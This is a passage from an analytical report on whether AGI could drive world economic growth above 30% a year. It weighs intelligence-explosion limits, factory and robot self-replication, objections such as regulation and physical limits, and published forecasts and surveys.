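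The 49% is not conditional on AGI. An AGI could do every research task, so only the efficiency condition would remain. If the uncertainty about the efficiency return is lognormal, which fits the reported interval well, the return has about a 56% chance of exceeding 1. This estimate doesn't account for the possibility that a shortage of chips for experiments or for training new models would stop the acceleration, because Tadepalli's model counts only the computing power that runs AI researchers.

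The capability estimate is also less certain than it appears in the calculation. It is based on measurements by the evaluation organisation METR of the length of software and research tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, and it assumes a particular distribution for the lengths of longer tasks. This uncertainty matters less for a forecast conditional on AGI, which takes the capability as given.

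Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that if AI progress accelerates, how fast it could go depends on the generation time, which is the time between one AI system and its improved successor. If the generation time stays at six months, ten years contain only twenty generations, so progress can be faster than exponential but can't become infinite. If it starts at six months and each generation takes 20% less time than the last, infinitely many fit into 30 months. Since training and testing always take some time, Ord expects the fastest phase to end when developers can no longer shorten the generation time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* also treats the length of the development cycle as a limit, and adds that rising research difficulty can end a period of acceleration.

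These limits make infinite growth less likely, but they allow a large finite gain. Erdil and Besiroglu thought the hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers, but it could run ten billion if software became a hundred times as efficient. Fast progress in software could therefore end the shortage of chips for cognitive work within a few years of AGI, without any new factories.

### From better AI to more output

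Faster progress in AI may not make gross world product grow faster. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. It is easy to check automatically whether a new algorithm runs faster, but much harder to check whether a business plan is good. AI could therefore improve quickly at algorithms, mathematics and programming but slowly at most other work.

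This distinction matters most before AGI, since AGI by definition also has the broad capabilities. But the weak-link calculations showed that even cognitive AGI can't raise output much faster than the physical economy can respond.

AI could also raise output by speeding up research in other fields. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI will more likely than not drive a century's worth of technological progress within ten years of matching human researchers. In the paper's model, this requires research effort to rise roughly a thousandfold over the decade if AI workers fully replace human researchers. The paper raises the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, but projects that AI's research capacity will grow at least ten-billion-fold.

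A century of progress in a decade wouldn't be enough by itself for explosive growth. The paper's baseline is productivity growth of 1.25% a year, so a century of progress raises productivity about 3.5-fold. Spread over ten years, that is 13% a year. With a fixed number of workers and capital keeping pace with output, the economy would grow by nearly 20% a year. Reaching the 30% threshold for explosive growth would also require a rapid increase in the number of AI workers or robots.

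The paper includes a serious objection to its own estimate, credited to Philip Trammell. Additional researchers might become less and less useful because much of the remaining work consists of experiments that must be done one after another. In one version of the model, ten million times as many researchers make productivity grow only about 13 times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Even with that many researchers, a century of progress in a decade would be barely possible.

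In a model by the economist Benjamin Jones (2025), AI's effect on research in each field depends on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks between them. Software research might therefore speed up far more than research into cancer treatments, where trials in patients take years however quickly AI proposes drugs.

### How fast machines could build machines

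For physical work, the pace depends on how quickly an economy can make more of its own equipment. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* starts from the time it takes to build power plants and high-tech factories, usually one to three years, though Tesla's Shanghai factory took ten months. As an example, it assumes that automated factories can build an equal number of new factories in two years, and that three-quarters of them do this while the rest make other goods. The number of factories then grows 32% a year, doubling about every 2.5 years.

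This is just above the threshold for explosive growth, so small changes in the assumptions matter.

| Time for factories to reproduce themselves | Growth if half make new factories | Growth if three-quarters do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 75% |
| 2 years | 22% | 32% |
| 3 years | 14% | 21% |

These figures also ignore wear and tear, and construction time differs from the time a factory needs to produce everything that goes into another factory. A car plant may take a year to build, but its steel, machine tools and electricity come from other suppliers, which would have to expand too.

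A figure for the whole economy avoids this problem. Reproducing all of America's capital in 2019 would have taken 3.5 years of total output, on the figures used earlier. If Americans had invested three-quarters of their output, capital would have grown by 21% a year before subtracting wear and tear. Cheap AI labour could raise this rate by running machines around the clock. If that doubled each machine's output, the rate would be 43%.

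*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a more favourable calculation for robots, in which a humanoid robot costs about $100,000 and replaces workers who earn $50,000 a year. The robot works nearly all the time, so it does the work of about five people, worth $250,000 a year. It costs perhaps $25,000 a year to run, so it pays for itself in less than six months. If its owner reinvests all the profit, the number of robots doubles about twice a year.

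The weak point of this calculation is that it values the robot's work at today's wages. Those wages reflect a shortage of workers, which robots that multiplied this fast would soon end. If the price of the work fell by 80%, the robot would earn $50,000 a year, or $25,000 after running costs, and would take four years to pay for itself. The calculation also assumes that the robot can do the job. The paper, published in 2025, compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots at the time with that of "an extremely drunk person".

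Mass production should make robots cheaper. The paper calculates that increasing production from about 10,000 humanoid robots a year to a billion would cut their cost by about 97.5% if it followed the same pattern as solar panels. But the solar industry took nearly half a century to increase its installed capacity 100,000-fold. Its history is good evidence that costs fall as production grows, but much weaker evidence that production can grow that much in a decade, which would require robot production to double about every seven months.

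Electricity supply would have to grow as well. According to the paper, solar panels covering less than 2% of the oceans or deserts could increase the world's energy use a hundredfold. If supply doubled every 2.5 years, the increase would take about 17 years. At present rates of use, it would also need about 20 billion tons of copper, three times the paper's total for known and estimated deposits. Better mining could extract copper from poorer ores, but new mines would have to open as quickly as new solar farms.

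Erdil and Besiroglu point out that China has sustained growth of about 10% a year and briefly reached about 15%, so 30% would require only doubling that peak. China's record shows that construction can go much faster than it usually does in rich countries. However, much of China's growth was catch-up growth, helped by imported machines. The world as a whole can't import machines, so every industry that makes equipment would have to expand together.

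The fastest estimates come from biology. Fruit flies can double their total mass in less than a week, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites them as a sign of how quickly complex machines might one day reproduce, without claiming that industry will match them. Flies need ready-made food, while a factory needs hundreds of refined materials, so the example is more useful as an argument against a low physical limit on growth rates than as a forecast for the first decades after AGI.

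Industry would also grow faster than total output for as long as other sectors lag behind. Manufacturing, mining and construction produce about a quarter of gross world product. If they grew by 32% a year while everything else grew by 3%, the world economy would at first grow by about 10%. The paper keeps physical expansion separate from GDP, partly because of the Baumol effect. A world with many more factories and robots could therefore still fall short of 30% growth in total output.

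### What data from before AGI can show

Ordinary economic statistics might give some warning of an approaching growth explosion. The economist William Nordhaus proposed seven tests for this in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). For example, if information technology were about to dominate growth, productivity growth should be speeding up, and both capital's share of income and information equipment's share of capital should be rising. Nordhaus concluded that an explosion was not near. Jones and Tonetti's finding that a falling share of American business income goes to computers supports the same conclusion.

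More recent figures show a large difference between AI companies and the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or about half a percentage point a year.

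AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year, and the total stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic reported that AI made its own staff roughly four times as productive. These self-reported gains are hard to interpret, but they have been rising.

A small industry can grow fast while barely changing overall economic growth. Suppose AI services make up 0.1% of world output and triple every year. They add 0.2 percentage points to growth in the first year, 0.6 in the second and 1.8 in the third, so national accounts would look fairly normal for two or three years. In the fourth year they would add more than five points. An industry that large probably couldn't keep tripling, but the example shows why slow growth today is weak evidence about growth a few years later.

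The survey is even weaker evidence about growth after AGI. Firms now buy tools that need human supervision, and they often have to reorganise their work before they benefit. An AGI could learn a job much as a new employee does, and could help with the reorganisation. The survey is therefore some evidence of how slowly firms change their habits, but little evidence of what they would do if they could hire AGI workers cheaply.

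Suppose a forecaster gives explosive growth a 40% chance if AGI is built. She thinks survey results like these were 80% likely if AGI would eventually cause explosive growth, and 90% likely if it would not. The survey should then lower her estimate only to about 37%. It might have a larger effect on her estimate of when AGI will arrive.

Data on construction are more useful than data on chatbot use for the period after AGI, because AGI would have to start with the mines, power grids and factories that already exist. If a new chip factory takes three years to build and its suppliers have no spare capacity, the first AI workers can plan the next one immediately but can't use the new factory's chips for several years. Shorter construction times, or robots that pay for themselves within months in ordinary workplaces, would be stronger evidence for a fast transition than another rise in the number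 of firms using chatbots.

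## Other objections, and whether any of them is decisive

An objection to explosive growth is decisive if its premises are very likely true and would, if true, keep growth below 30% a year. Some objections meet only one of these conditions. Physics limits the size of the economy, but if the limit is a thousand times today's output, growth could still run at 30% a year for 26 years. A strict worldwide ban on AI workers would keep growth low while it lasted, but nearly every large country would have to agree to it and enforce it for decades.

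Erdil and Besiroglu judge how likely each of nine objections is to block explosive growth, and an appendix defines their terms as probabilities. "Exceptionally unlikely" means below 1%, "about as likely as not" 33–66%, "likely" 66–90%, "very likely" 90–99% and "virtually certain" above 99%. They use only two steps of this scale in their nine judgments.

| Objection | Verdict | Chance that it blocks explosive growth |
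|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Unlikely | 10–33% |
| Land, energy and slow-building capital | Unlikely | 10–33% |
| Slow automation | Unlikely | 10–33% |
| AI too unreliable or misaligned to use | Unlikely | 10–33% |
| Statistics that miss the gains | Unlikely | 10–33% |
| Research harder than expected | Very unlikely | 1–10% |
| Preference for human work | Very unlikely | 1–10% |
| Earlier technologies didn't speed up growth | Very unlikely | 1–10% |
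| Physical limits | Very unlikely | 1–10% |

Each verdict combines the two tests, so "unlikely" can mean either that an objection's premises are doubtful or that they are probably true but wouldn't keep growth below 30%.

### Regulation

Governments could restrict the largest training runs, bar AI from courtrooms and hospitals unless a person supervises it, or interpret copyright so strictly that developers lose most of their training data. Erdil and Besiroglu think this is more feasible than it once seemed, because training a leading model takes huge data centres, which are hard to hide.

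They doubt that limits on training would hold for long. They cite estimates from image recognition that the computation needed for a given result halves every 9 to 16 months, which would reduce it by a factor of between 180 and 10,000 over ten years. Inspectors would then have to watch many small data centres instead of a few large ones. The human brain runs on little energy and learns from little data, so in principle an AGI could too. Enforcement might eventually require surveillance on a scale no state has attempted.

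This argument is much weaker against limits on use. Someone might train an AGI in secret, but nobody could secretly put a billion AI workers and robots to work, and explosive growth needs work on that scale. Whether limits on use last therefore depends on whether governments would want to keep them.

Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI regulation to be less like the regulation of nuclear power and more like nuclear arms control, which hasn't stopped the weapons from spreading. AI offers far larger economic gains than nuclear power did, and a military advantage as well. But arms control has limited the spread. Eighty years after the first bomb, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, though many others could have built them. An AI treaty that worked equally well could delay explosive growth for a long time, unless one of the countries outside it had a large economy.

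Their historical case is England, which from the 1780s to the 1840s banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery. Smugglers got workers, machines and blueprints out anyway, and the government eventually gave up. This is good evidence that one country can't keep a valuable technology to itself, but poor evidence about whether governments can limit a technology at home, because England wanted its own factories to use the machines.

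The economist Benjamin Jones, who reviewed Davidson's study in 2021, made a more relevant comparison, with countries that don't fully use existing technologies. Most people live in such countries, and their consumption is 5 to 20 times lower than in the richest countries, or even 100 times lower. Existing technology could raise a poor country's output about tenfold, yet bad government has often kept it out for decades. This counts against Erdil and Besiroglu's claim that there are few historical examples of governments regulating something that could raise output that much. Jones also expects people whose equipment or skills would lose their value, such as airline pilots, doctors and lawyers, to try to block the change.

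Davidson answered that poor countries also lack skilled workers, which AI could supply, and that skilled people who move to poor countries usually still earn high salaries. Samuel Hammond notes in *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) that migrants from poor countries to the United States immediately close more than 40% of the wage gap with Americans. Their skills haven't changed, so much of the gap must come from technology and institutions. AI workers would therefore help a badly governed country less than Davidson hopes.

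In *The Great Inflection?* (2023), Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, and Besiroglu disagree about whether political resistance would last. Besiroglu suggests that if human labour loses most of its value and AI can help suppress protests, those who profit from AI could end up shaping the rules. Clancy replies that this assumes AI will be as powerful as Besiroglu expects, which is part of what they disagree about.

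Regulation would prevent explosive growth only if nearly all large economies kept strict limits in place, because a single large, permissive economy could eventually lift world growth by itself. Bad government in poor countries has never stopped the richest ones from adopting new technology. "Unlikely" seems fair for the chance that regulation prevents explosive growth through 2100. The probability should be higher for the first ten years after AGI, because a delay would be enough to prevent it in that period.

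### Land, energy, equipment and physical limits

According to Erdil and Besiroglu, people have built on about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and they use about a thousandth as much energy as the Earth receives from the sun. Even if we never used land or energy more efficiently, output could grow about 67-fold before the land ran out and a thousandfold before the energy did. At 30% growth a year, output would reach those limits in about 16 and 26 years, so neither would prevent a decade of explosive growth.

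The laws of physics allow far more. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that computers on Earth could in principle run 10<sup>17</sup> virtual workers, about ten million times the world's population. Davidson considers a subtler objection, that each essential task has its own physical limit and the first task to reach its limit will hold back all the others. He argues that if this were a serious threat this century, it would be surprising that none of the economy's many tasks has reached its limit already.

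None of this settles how fast the economy could expand into the available room. Benjamin Jones points out that doubling productivity every two and a half years would require new kinds of equipment and infrastructure, a bigger change than going from horses to aeroplanes. He doubts that an economy could replace its capital so quickly. The harder problem is building the new equipment fast enough, because the old equipment wouldn't have to be scrapped. If the capital stock grew by 30% a year, everything built before the boom would make up only 7% of it after ten years, even if all of it stayed in use.

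Scarce materials could slow that down. In his debate with Clancy, Besiroglu argues that a material can seriously limit growth only if the economy needs it, advanced technology can't replace it, and even a huge effort couldn't increase the supply tenfold. Clancy mentions rare earth metals but doesn't try to show that they meet these conditions.

Time is harder to replace. Clancy notes that crops need time to grow and that people have only so many hours a day for films and games. Jones points out that self-driving cars would replace drivers, but twice as many cars wouldn't get anyone to work in half the time, and might cause traffic jams. These examples are a problem for growth models in which doubling the machines and workers doubles output.

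Hammond applies the same reasoning to consumption as a whole. The television host Jay Leno owns far more cars than he can drive, because he has no more hours in a day than anyone else. If people can't make use of much more than the rich already have, factories will eventually make goods that nobody wants.

That point is still a long way off. Davidson told Jones that the world's average income was about $10,000 a year, while some people consumed $1 million a year. Raising everyone to that level would multiply output a hundredfold. The true figure is lower, because some of what rich people buy, such as beachfront land, is in fixed supply. Jones objected that poor countries would first have to solve the problems of government that keep them poor. That is a reason to doubt that the boom would reach everyone, but it doesn't mean that demand would run out.

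### AI that nobody can trust with the work

An AI system may do a job well in tests and still be too unreliable or too dangerous to use. Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of language models that cite papers that don't exist. If developers can't eliminate such errors, people will have to check the output wherever facts matter. Developers worried about misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals they didn't intend, might also build AI that leaves important decisions to people.

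If people must check AI's work, the time that checking takes limits output. If checking a piece of work takes a tenth as long as doing it, a workforce made up entirely of checkers could approve ten times as much work as it now produces. Spread over ten years, that increase would be growth of 26% a year. If checking takes a twentieth as long, output could rise twentyfold, or 35% a year over the same period. A modest difference in reliability could therefore determine whether supervised AI produces a full decade of explosive growth, although either limit would allow a single year of it.

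Ordinary unreliability matters less in a forecast that assumes AGI. AI that does a job about as well as a person makes about as few serious mistakes, so employers wouldn't need to check it more closely than they check their staff. If they do need to, AGI probably hasn't arrived. Misalignment remains a concern, because a system can be capable of doing a job and still act against the interests of whoever uses it.

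How much misalignment would slow deployment depends on whom it harms. If misaligned AI mainly harms the companies that use it, they will limit its use even without laws or international cooperation. If it mainly harms other people, companies will still have a reason to use it, and only regulation would stop them. Erdil and Besiroglu don't settle which is more likely. They also consider the evidence too weak to rely on the common assumption that misaligned AI would behave well until it became very capable, which would encourage companies to deploy it.

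### Research that gets harder

In the semi-endogenous model, growth accelerates only if *r* + *b* exceeds 1, where *r* measures the returns to research and *b* the returns to everything that investment can buy. The usual estimate of *r* is 0.32, but Hammond thinks it will tend towards zero without a major breakthrough. He cites the finding by Bloom and his co-authors that American research productivity halves every 13 years. If *r* is zero and *b* is at most 1, growth can't accelerate.

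Erdil and Besiroglu's other model has no technological progress, but growth in it could still reach 30% if AI workers are cheap enough. They therefore consider research difficulty very unlikely to block explosive growth. Hammond objects that steady growth in this kind of model requires exactly constant returns. If *b* is even slightly below 1, growth eventually fades.

Hammond is right that growth would fade, but it may fade slowly. Suppose growth starts at 40% a year, people invest a constant share of output and technology stands still. If *b* is 0.95, growth is still about 36% after the capital stock, including AI workers, has grown tenfold, and 32% after it has grown a hundredfold. If *b* is 0.7, growth falls below 30% before the capital stock has tripled. His argument therefore works only if returns are well below constant. He expects AI to speed up growth for a time, perhaps dramatically,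 but doubts that growth could stay at 30%. That forecast is compatible with explosive growth if the definition requires only one year of it.

Returns to research also differ between fields. Estimates that Davidson cites imply an *r* of about 5 for computer hardware and nearly 7 for machine-learning software, if doubling research effort doubles the pace of discovery. Research could therefore keep making AI workers cheaper even if it stalled in most other fields.

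Much research also involves waiting. Clancy gives the example of rockets, which engineers have to build, launch and sometimes lose. Besiroglu replies that a richer society could launch a hundred designs at once instead of one a year, design its experiments better and replace some with simulations. Clancy considers this speculative. Parallel testing works when engineers can list the promising designs in advance, but it helps much less when each result determines what to test next, or when physicists need a bigger particle collider to choose between theories, which is Jones's example.

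### Statistics that miss the gains

AI could transform people's lives without official figures ever showing 30% growth. Statisticians can take years to account for new products such as electric cars, and GDP leaves out most of the value people get from free services such as Wikipedia.

Erdil and Besiroglu reply that past errors in measuring GDP were small. They cite an estimate that including free online content would have raised annual American growth by only 0.03 percentage points between 1995 and 2014, when it averaged 2.5%. They also point out that early GDP estimates in rich countries don't differ systematically from later, more complete ones. The second argument is weak because both sets of estimates use similar methods and could miss the same improvements.

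Erdil and Besiroglu put the contribution of free goods at no more than about a tenth of GDP growth. If statisticians missed a tenth of all growth, they would report a true rate of 33% as about 30%, so the error would affect whether growth counted as explosive only if the true rate was between 30% and 33%. They would have to miss more than two-fifths of growth to report a true rate of 50% as less than 30%.

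Hammond imagines a more radical case, in which people live in virtual worlds and can each own a thousand virtual cars for the price of the electricity. They would feel far richer while the production of ordinary goods collapsed. A forecast of gross world product should not count this as explosive growth, because the low gross world product figure would be accurate. Erdil and Besiroglu care more about what AI can do in the physical world, and they consider it exceptionally unlikely that poor measurement would hide an explosion of that kind.

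### Growth far outside anything observed

Growth of 30% a year may seem too far outside experience to take seriously, since even China at its fastest couldn't sustain much more than 10%. Davidson answers that the same reasoning would have failed in 1750, when growth had never been above 0.3%, because it would have ruled out the 3% that came later.

Benjamin Jones thinks measuring the rise in growth as a ratio is misleading, because growth in the distant past was close to zero and nobody knows it precisely. Growth has risen tenfold if the old rate was 0.3% and a hundredfold if it was 0.03%, and another hundredfold rise would mean 300% a year. He thinks we can be sure only that growth has risen by about three percentage points. Davidson accepted that this weakens his argument, but pointed out that an economist in 1600 who looked only at past differences would have wrongly expected a rise of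 a few tenths of a point at most. History therefore neither sets an upper limit on growth nor shows that 30% is achievable.

Jones also points out that 25 years of 30% growth would make people about 700 times richer. Average income in the United States is now about 100 times what a person needs to survive, so the boom would have to produce several times the whole historical rise in living standards within a generation. He concedes that a single decade of 30% growth seems more plausible.

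A related objection is that electricity, cars and computers didn't speed up growth. Clancy adds that machines have been replacing dockworkers and human calculators for generations, and rising wages have given firms ever stronger reasons to automate, yet growth has stayed steady. The reply is that AGI would replace workers in general, which none of these machines could do.

Neither objection is decisive, because a lack of precedent can't keep growth below 30%. It is a reason to start from a low probability before considering what is special about AI. A forecaster who starts from a historical base rate has already accounted for the lack of precedent and shouldn't lower her estimate for it again.

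### Why explosive growth can still be unlikely

None of these objections passes both tests, but that doesn't make explosive growth likely. If nine independent objections each have a 10% chance of blocking it, the chance that none of them blocks it is 0.9<sup>9</sup>, or 39%. If instead either all nine block it or none does, the chance is 90%.

We can do the same with Erdil and Besiroglu's verdicts by assuming that each of the five "unlikely" objections has a 20% chance of blocking explosive growth and each of the four "very unlikely" ones has a 5% chance. If the objections are independent, the chance that none of them blocks explosive growth is 0.8<sup>5</sup> × 0.95<sup>4</sup>, or 27%. If they overlap as much as possible, it is 80%. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not" given AGI, which falls between these figures.

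They expect overlap because several objections depend on how useful large amounts of intelligence are. If AI workers are very good at solving problems, they will find substitutes for scarce materials, speed up research and help make AI safe, and governments will have more to lose by restricting them. If AI workers are less capable, these obstacles will tend to persist together. Clancy suspects they will be less capable. He distrusts long-range forecasts based on pure reasoning because the world is full of surprises, and he thinks the same limit on reasoning will make AI less powerful than many expect.

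The elasticity of substitution between tasks is another shared cause. If it is low, a few tasks that stay human can hold back the whole economy, whether they stay human because of the law, safety concerns or customers' preferences. The elasticity also affects how much slow automation matters. Measurement errors and physical limits have little to do with either cause, so the objections based on them are closer to independent.

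Suppose there is a 25% chance that intelligence is less useful than expected, and that each of the nine objections has a 31% chance of succeeding if it is and a 3% chance if it isn't. Each objection still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that none succeeds is 58%, compared with 39% if the objections were independent.

Some objections may instead become stronger as others weaken. More capable AI would overcome more technical obstacles, but it would also displace more workers and frighten more people, which could lead to stricter regulation. This kind of dependence can make the chance that no objection succeeds lower than if the objections were independent. If nine objections each had a 10% chance of succeeding, and no two could both succeed, the chance that none does would be only 10%.

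All these calculations treat each objection as either blocking explosive growth or having no effect. Clancy instead expects bottlenecks to add up across industries, though he doesn't think any single one would be enough to block it. He expects materials to hold back some industries, and time, data or regulation to hold back others. The industries without obstacles would then count for little in GDP because of the Baumol effect.

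Suppose growth would be 60% a year without obstacles, and five obstacles each reduce the growth rate by 15%. Any one of them would leave growth at 51%, so none would be decisive alone, but together they would reduce it to 27%. The result depends heavily on how fast growth would be without the obstacles. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model without technological progress, a saving rate of 20% gives growth of 30% a year if an AI worker costs $15,000, and 151% if one costs $1,500. Any one of the five obstacles would prevent explosive growth at the higher cost, while all five together would still leave growth at 67% at the lower cost.

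## Probabilities that experts, forecasters and markets have given

Published forecasts put the implied chance of explosive growth given AGI anywhere from about 75% down to 10% or less. The high figures come from a few researchers who have studied the question in depth, and the low ones from a survey of economists, AI specialists and skilled forecasters. Hardly any of these people answered the same question, so a forecaster has to check the condition, growth threshold and deadline behind each figure before comparing it with the others.

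### Researchers who study explosive growth

Davidson gives two figures for the probability of explosive growth if sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time. The figure in his main text, more than one third, is a minimum, and the figure in an appendix, about 60%, is his best guess. He multiplies the minimum by a chance of more than 30% that such AI arrives in time, to get an overall probability of more than 10%.

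His best guesses are tentative. He got the 60% by multiplying other estimates, and writes that he would have said about 75% if he had chosen it directly. On a different day, his overall figure of about 30% might be as low as 15% or as high as 60%. Part of that range comes from uncertainty about whether the AI arrives in time. His best guesses imply roughly even odds that it does, so an overall figure of 60% would require higher odds, even if he were certain the AI would cause explosive growth. The only conclusion he considers robust is that explosive growth, steady growth and slowing growth each deserve a probability above 10%.

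Erdil and Besiroglu give even odds that both automation and explosive growth will happen this century, so their probability of explosive growth given automation must be at least 50%. It would be 63% if they thought automation was 80% likely, and 83% if they thought it was 60% likely. They also call explosive growth "about as likely as not" given AGI, which puts the same conditional probability between 33% and 66%. The two statements are consistent only if that probability is between 50% and 66% and they think automation this century is at least 76% likely.

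On the conditional question, then, they roughly agree with Davidson, even though they quote his overall 30% as if it were conditional.

Ajeya Cotra, Davidson's colleague at Open Philanthropy, gave a much higher number. Her 2020 draft report put the probability of "transformative AI", defined as AI that drives world growth to 20–30% a year, at about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. Taken literally, the 2100 figure is an 80% joint probability of growth near or above the explosive threshold. But Cotra's method estimates when developers will be able to afford the computation to train such a system, not whether the system would have that effect on growth. Her figure is therefore evidence about when AGI might arrive, and Davidson wrote his study partly to find out whether economics gave any reason to dismiss it.

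### The 2026 survey

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" and 401 members of the American public. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly from a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents about eight hours on average.

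Respondents considered three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the "slow" one, AI is a capable assistant that can write a decent literature review. In the "moderate" one, it can do almost any freelance programming job that would take a person five days. In the "rapid" one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory. A capability counts only if AI can provide it as cheaply and reliably as a person. The rapid scenario is therefore close to AGI with physical tasks included, though it covers most tasks rather than all. Respondents also had to allow for laws or habits that might delay AI's use.

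Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average. The table shows the US economic growth each group expected in 2045–49 if that scenario occurred.

| Group | Average chance of rapid scenario | Median growth forecast | Median 10th and 90th percentiles | 90th percentile, upper quartile of respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14% | 3.5% | 1.0% and 7.0% | 10.0% |
| AI specialists | 16% | 5.3% | 2.3% and 9.3% | 15.9% |
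| Superforecasters | 13% | 4.0% | 1.0% and 7.0% | 11.9% |
| General public | 18% | 4.5% | 2.5% and 7.1% | 11.1% |

Accounts of the study give growth in the rapid scenario as either 3.5%, the economists' median, or about 4%, the median for economists and AI specialists together. The study's abstract calls this combined group "experts". Both figures are about the same as American growth in the 1950s and 1960s. They are well above the 2.5% that economists expected without assuming any scenario, but far below 30%.

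In written explanations for their forecasts, the economists often pointed to the decades that passed before electricity, cars and personal computers raised productivity, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its own study. They also expected shortages of chips and energy, slow construction of power plants and data centres, an ageing population and trade wars to hold growth back. Several doubted that a developed country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has.

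Some of these reasons apply to AGI better than others. Construction times would still matter, but an ageing population would matter much less if machines could do the work. So would people leaving the workforce, which some economists worried would hurt growth. These economists seem to have treated the AI in the scenario as a powerful tool for human workers, even though its description says it outperforms them. Karger and colleagues similarly noticed that when respondents departed from the description, they most often assumed that robots would progress more slowly than it said.

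### What the answers imply about 30% growth

At least three-quarters of the respondents in every group gave 30% growth in 2045–49 a chance of no more than 10%, even in the rapid scenario. This follows from their 90th-percentile forecasts, the growth rates that they thought had only a 10% chance of being too low. For three-quarters of the AI specialists, that rate was 15.9% or less, so they gave 30% growth a chance of at most 10%. The same reasoning applies to the other groups. We can infer almost nothing about the chance of 30% growth from a median forecast of 3.5%, because someone who thinks explosive growth is 40% likely could still give a low median.

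We don't know how far below 10% their probabilities would be. A lognormal distribution (a smooth, right-skewed curve) fitted to the AI specialists' median of 5.3% and 90th percentile of 9.3% gives about a 1 in 25,000 chance of 30% growth. But someone who gave explosive growth a 5% chance, and otherwise expected growth of around 5%, could have reported nearly the same percentiles. The survey therefore supports an upper limit of 10% for most respondents but can't distinguish 5% from practically zero. The remaining quarter of each group may have given explosive growth a much higher probability. The study's combined distributions don't reveal these probabilities either, because Karger and colleagues capped forecasts at 10% growth when they pooled them, though they mention that some experts' forecasts were well above the cap.

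This ceiling is the best evidence that informed people disagree with Davidson, but it applies to a narrower event than explosive growth after AGI. The survey covered average growth in 2025–29 and 2045–49, but not the fifteen years in between. A forecaster who expected AI to reach the rapid scenario in 2030 and set off a boom from 2033 to 2043 could still have predicted ordinary growth for 2045–49. The questions were also only about the United States, and a single year of very fast growth may not be apparent in a five-year average.

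These gaps may not explain most of the difference. In the rapid scenario, AI specialists expected growth of 3.7% in 2025–29 and 5.3% in 2045–49, which looks like a gradual rise with no boom in the years between. In their explanations, economists described slow adoption and persistent bottlenecks. Few people with those views would have predicted explosive growth in the 2030s if the survey had included that question.

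The sample is a bigger concern. Only 147 of the 4,866 economists and AI specialists invited completed the survey, about 3%. The Forecasting Research Institute calls the 69 economists "leading", but only two came from the group of well-known economists that the researchers tried to recruit. The participating economists were younger and less cited than those invited. Reweighting by experience and region made little difference to the results, but it can't correct for differences in opinion between people who take an eight-hour survey about AI and people who don't.

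In February 2026, a separate panel of AI experts, economists and forecasters answered a shorter version of the survey. Its economists gave the rapid scenario a median chance of 20%, compared with 10% in the main study, but their growth forecast for 2045–49 in that scenario was 4.0%, only half a percentage point above the main study's. The panel's computer scientists expected 5.5%, and three-quarters of them put their 90th percentile at 15.9% or less. The expectation of moderate growth therefore doesn't depend on one small group of respondents.

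### Older surveys and forecasting platforms

Economists gave similar answers in an earlier survey that did not ask about AI. *Uncertainty in forecasts of long-run economic growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018) surveyed experts on growth up to 2100. As Davidson reports, the experts expected world income per person to grow by 2.1% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Each expert thought there was at least a 90% chance that average growth would stay below 5%.

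That is weaker evidence against explosive growth than it looks, because the forecasts are averages over about ninety years. If income per person grew by 30% a year for one decade and by 2% a year for the other eight, the average would be 4.8%, still below 5%. If the experts' views followed a normal curve, they gave an average of 4.8% or more a chance of less than 1%, so they didn't expect an explosive decade. A single year of 30% growth would raise the average only from 2% to about 2.3%, so we can't infer from the forecasts whether they expected one.

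The experts may also not have considered explosive growth. Davidson points out that the researchers showed them growth rates for 1900–2000, but not the longer record of acceleration or any mechanism, such as advanced AI, that could restart it. The experts rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10.

AI researchers have given much higher probabilities on a related question. In 2016 and 2022, the research group AI Impacts asked authors at major AI conferences to assume that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. It then asked how likely this was to make technological progress dramatically faster, for instance ten times as fast. In both surveys, the median answer was 20% within two years and 80% within thirty.

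These researchers know a lot about AI but have no special knowledge of economic growth, and faster technological progress isn't the same as faster growth in output. Even if technology advanced ten times as fast, explosive growth would require a rapid increase in AI workers or robots. The answers are most useful for showing how much the deadline matters, since moving it from two years to thirty raised the median probability from 20% to 80%.

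Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, where anyone can post a probability, are another possible source. Their forecasts are valuable because the platform scores them once the outcome is clear, which rewards accuracy and shows who forecasts well. A question about growth after AGI can't be scored until several years after AGI arrives, so until then a platform's figure is closer to an opinion poll of its users.

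The next table lists the figures. The entry for the 2026 survey is an upper bound calculated from its percentiles, because the respondents did not give a probability for 30% growth.

| Source | Threshold | Condition | Deadline | Probability | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2021, main text | World growth above 30% a year | Sufficiently advanced AI | 2100 | Over 1/3 | Conditional |
| Davidson, 2021, main text | World growth above 30% a year | None | 2100 | Over 10% | Joint |
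| Davidson, 2021, appendix | Over 30% a year per head for over ten years | AI robots | Starts by 2100 | About 60% | Conditional |
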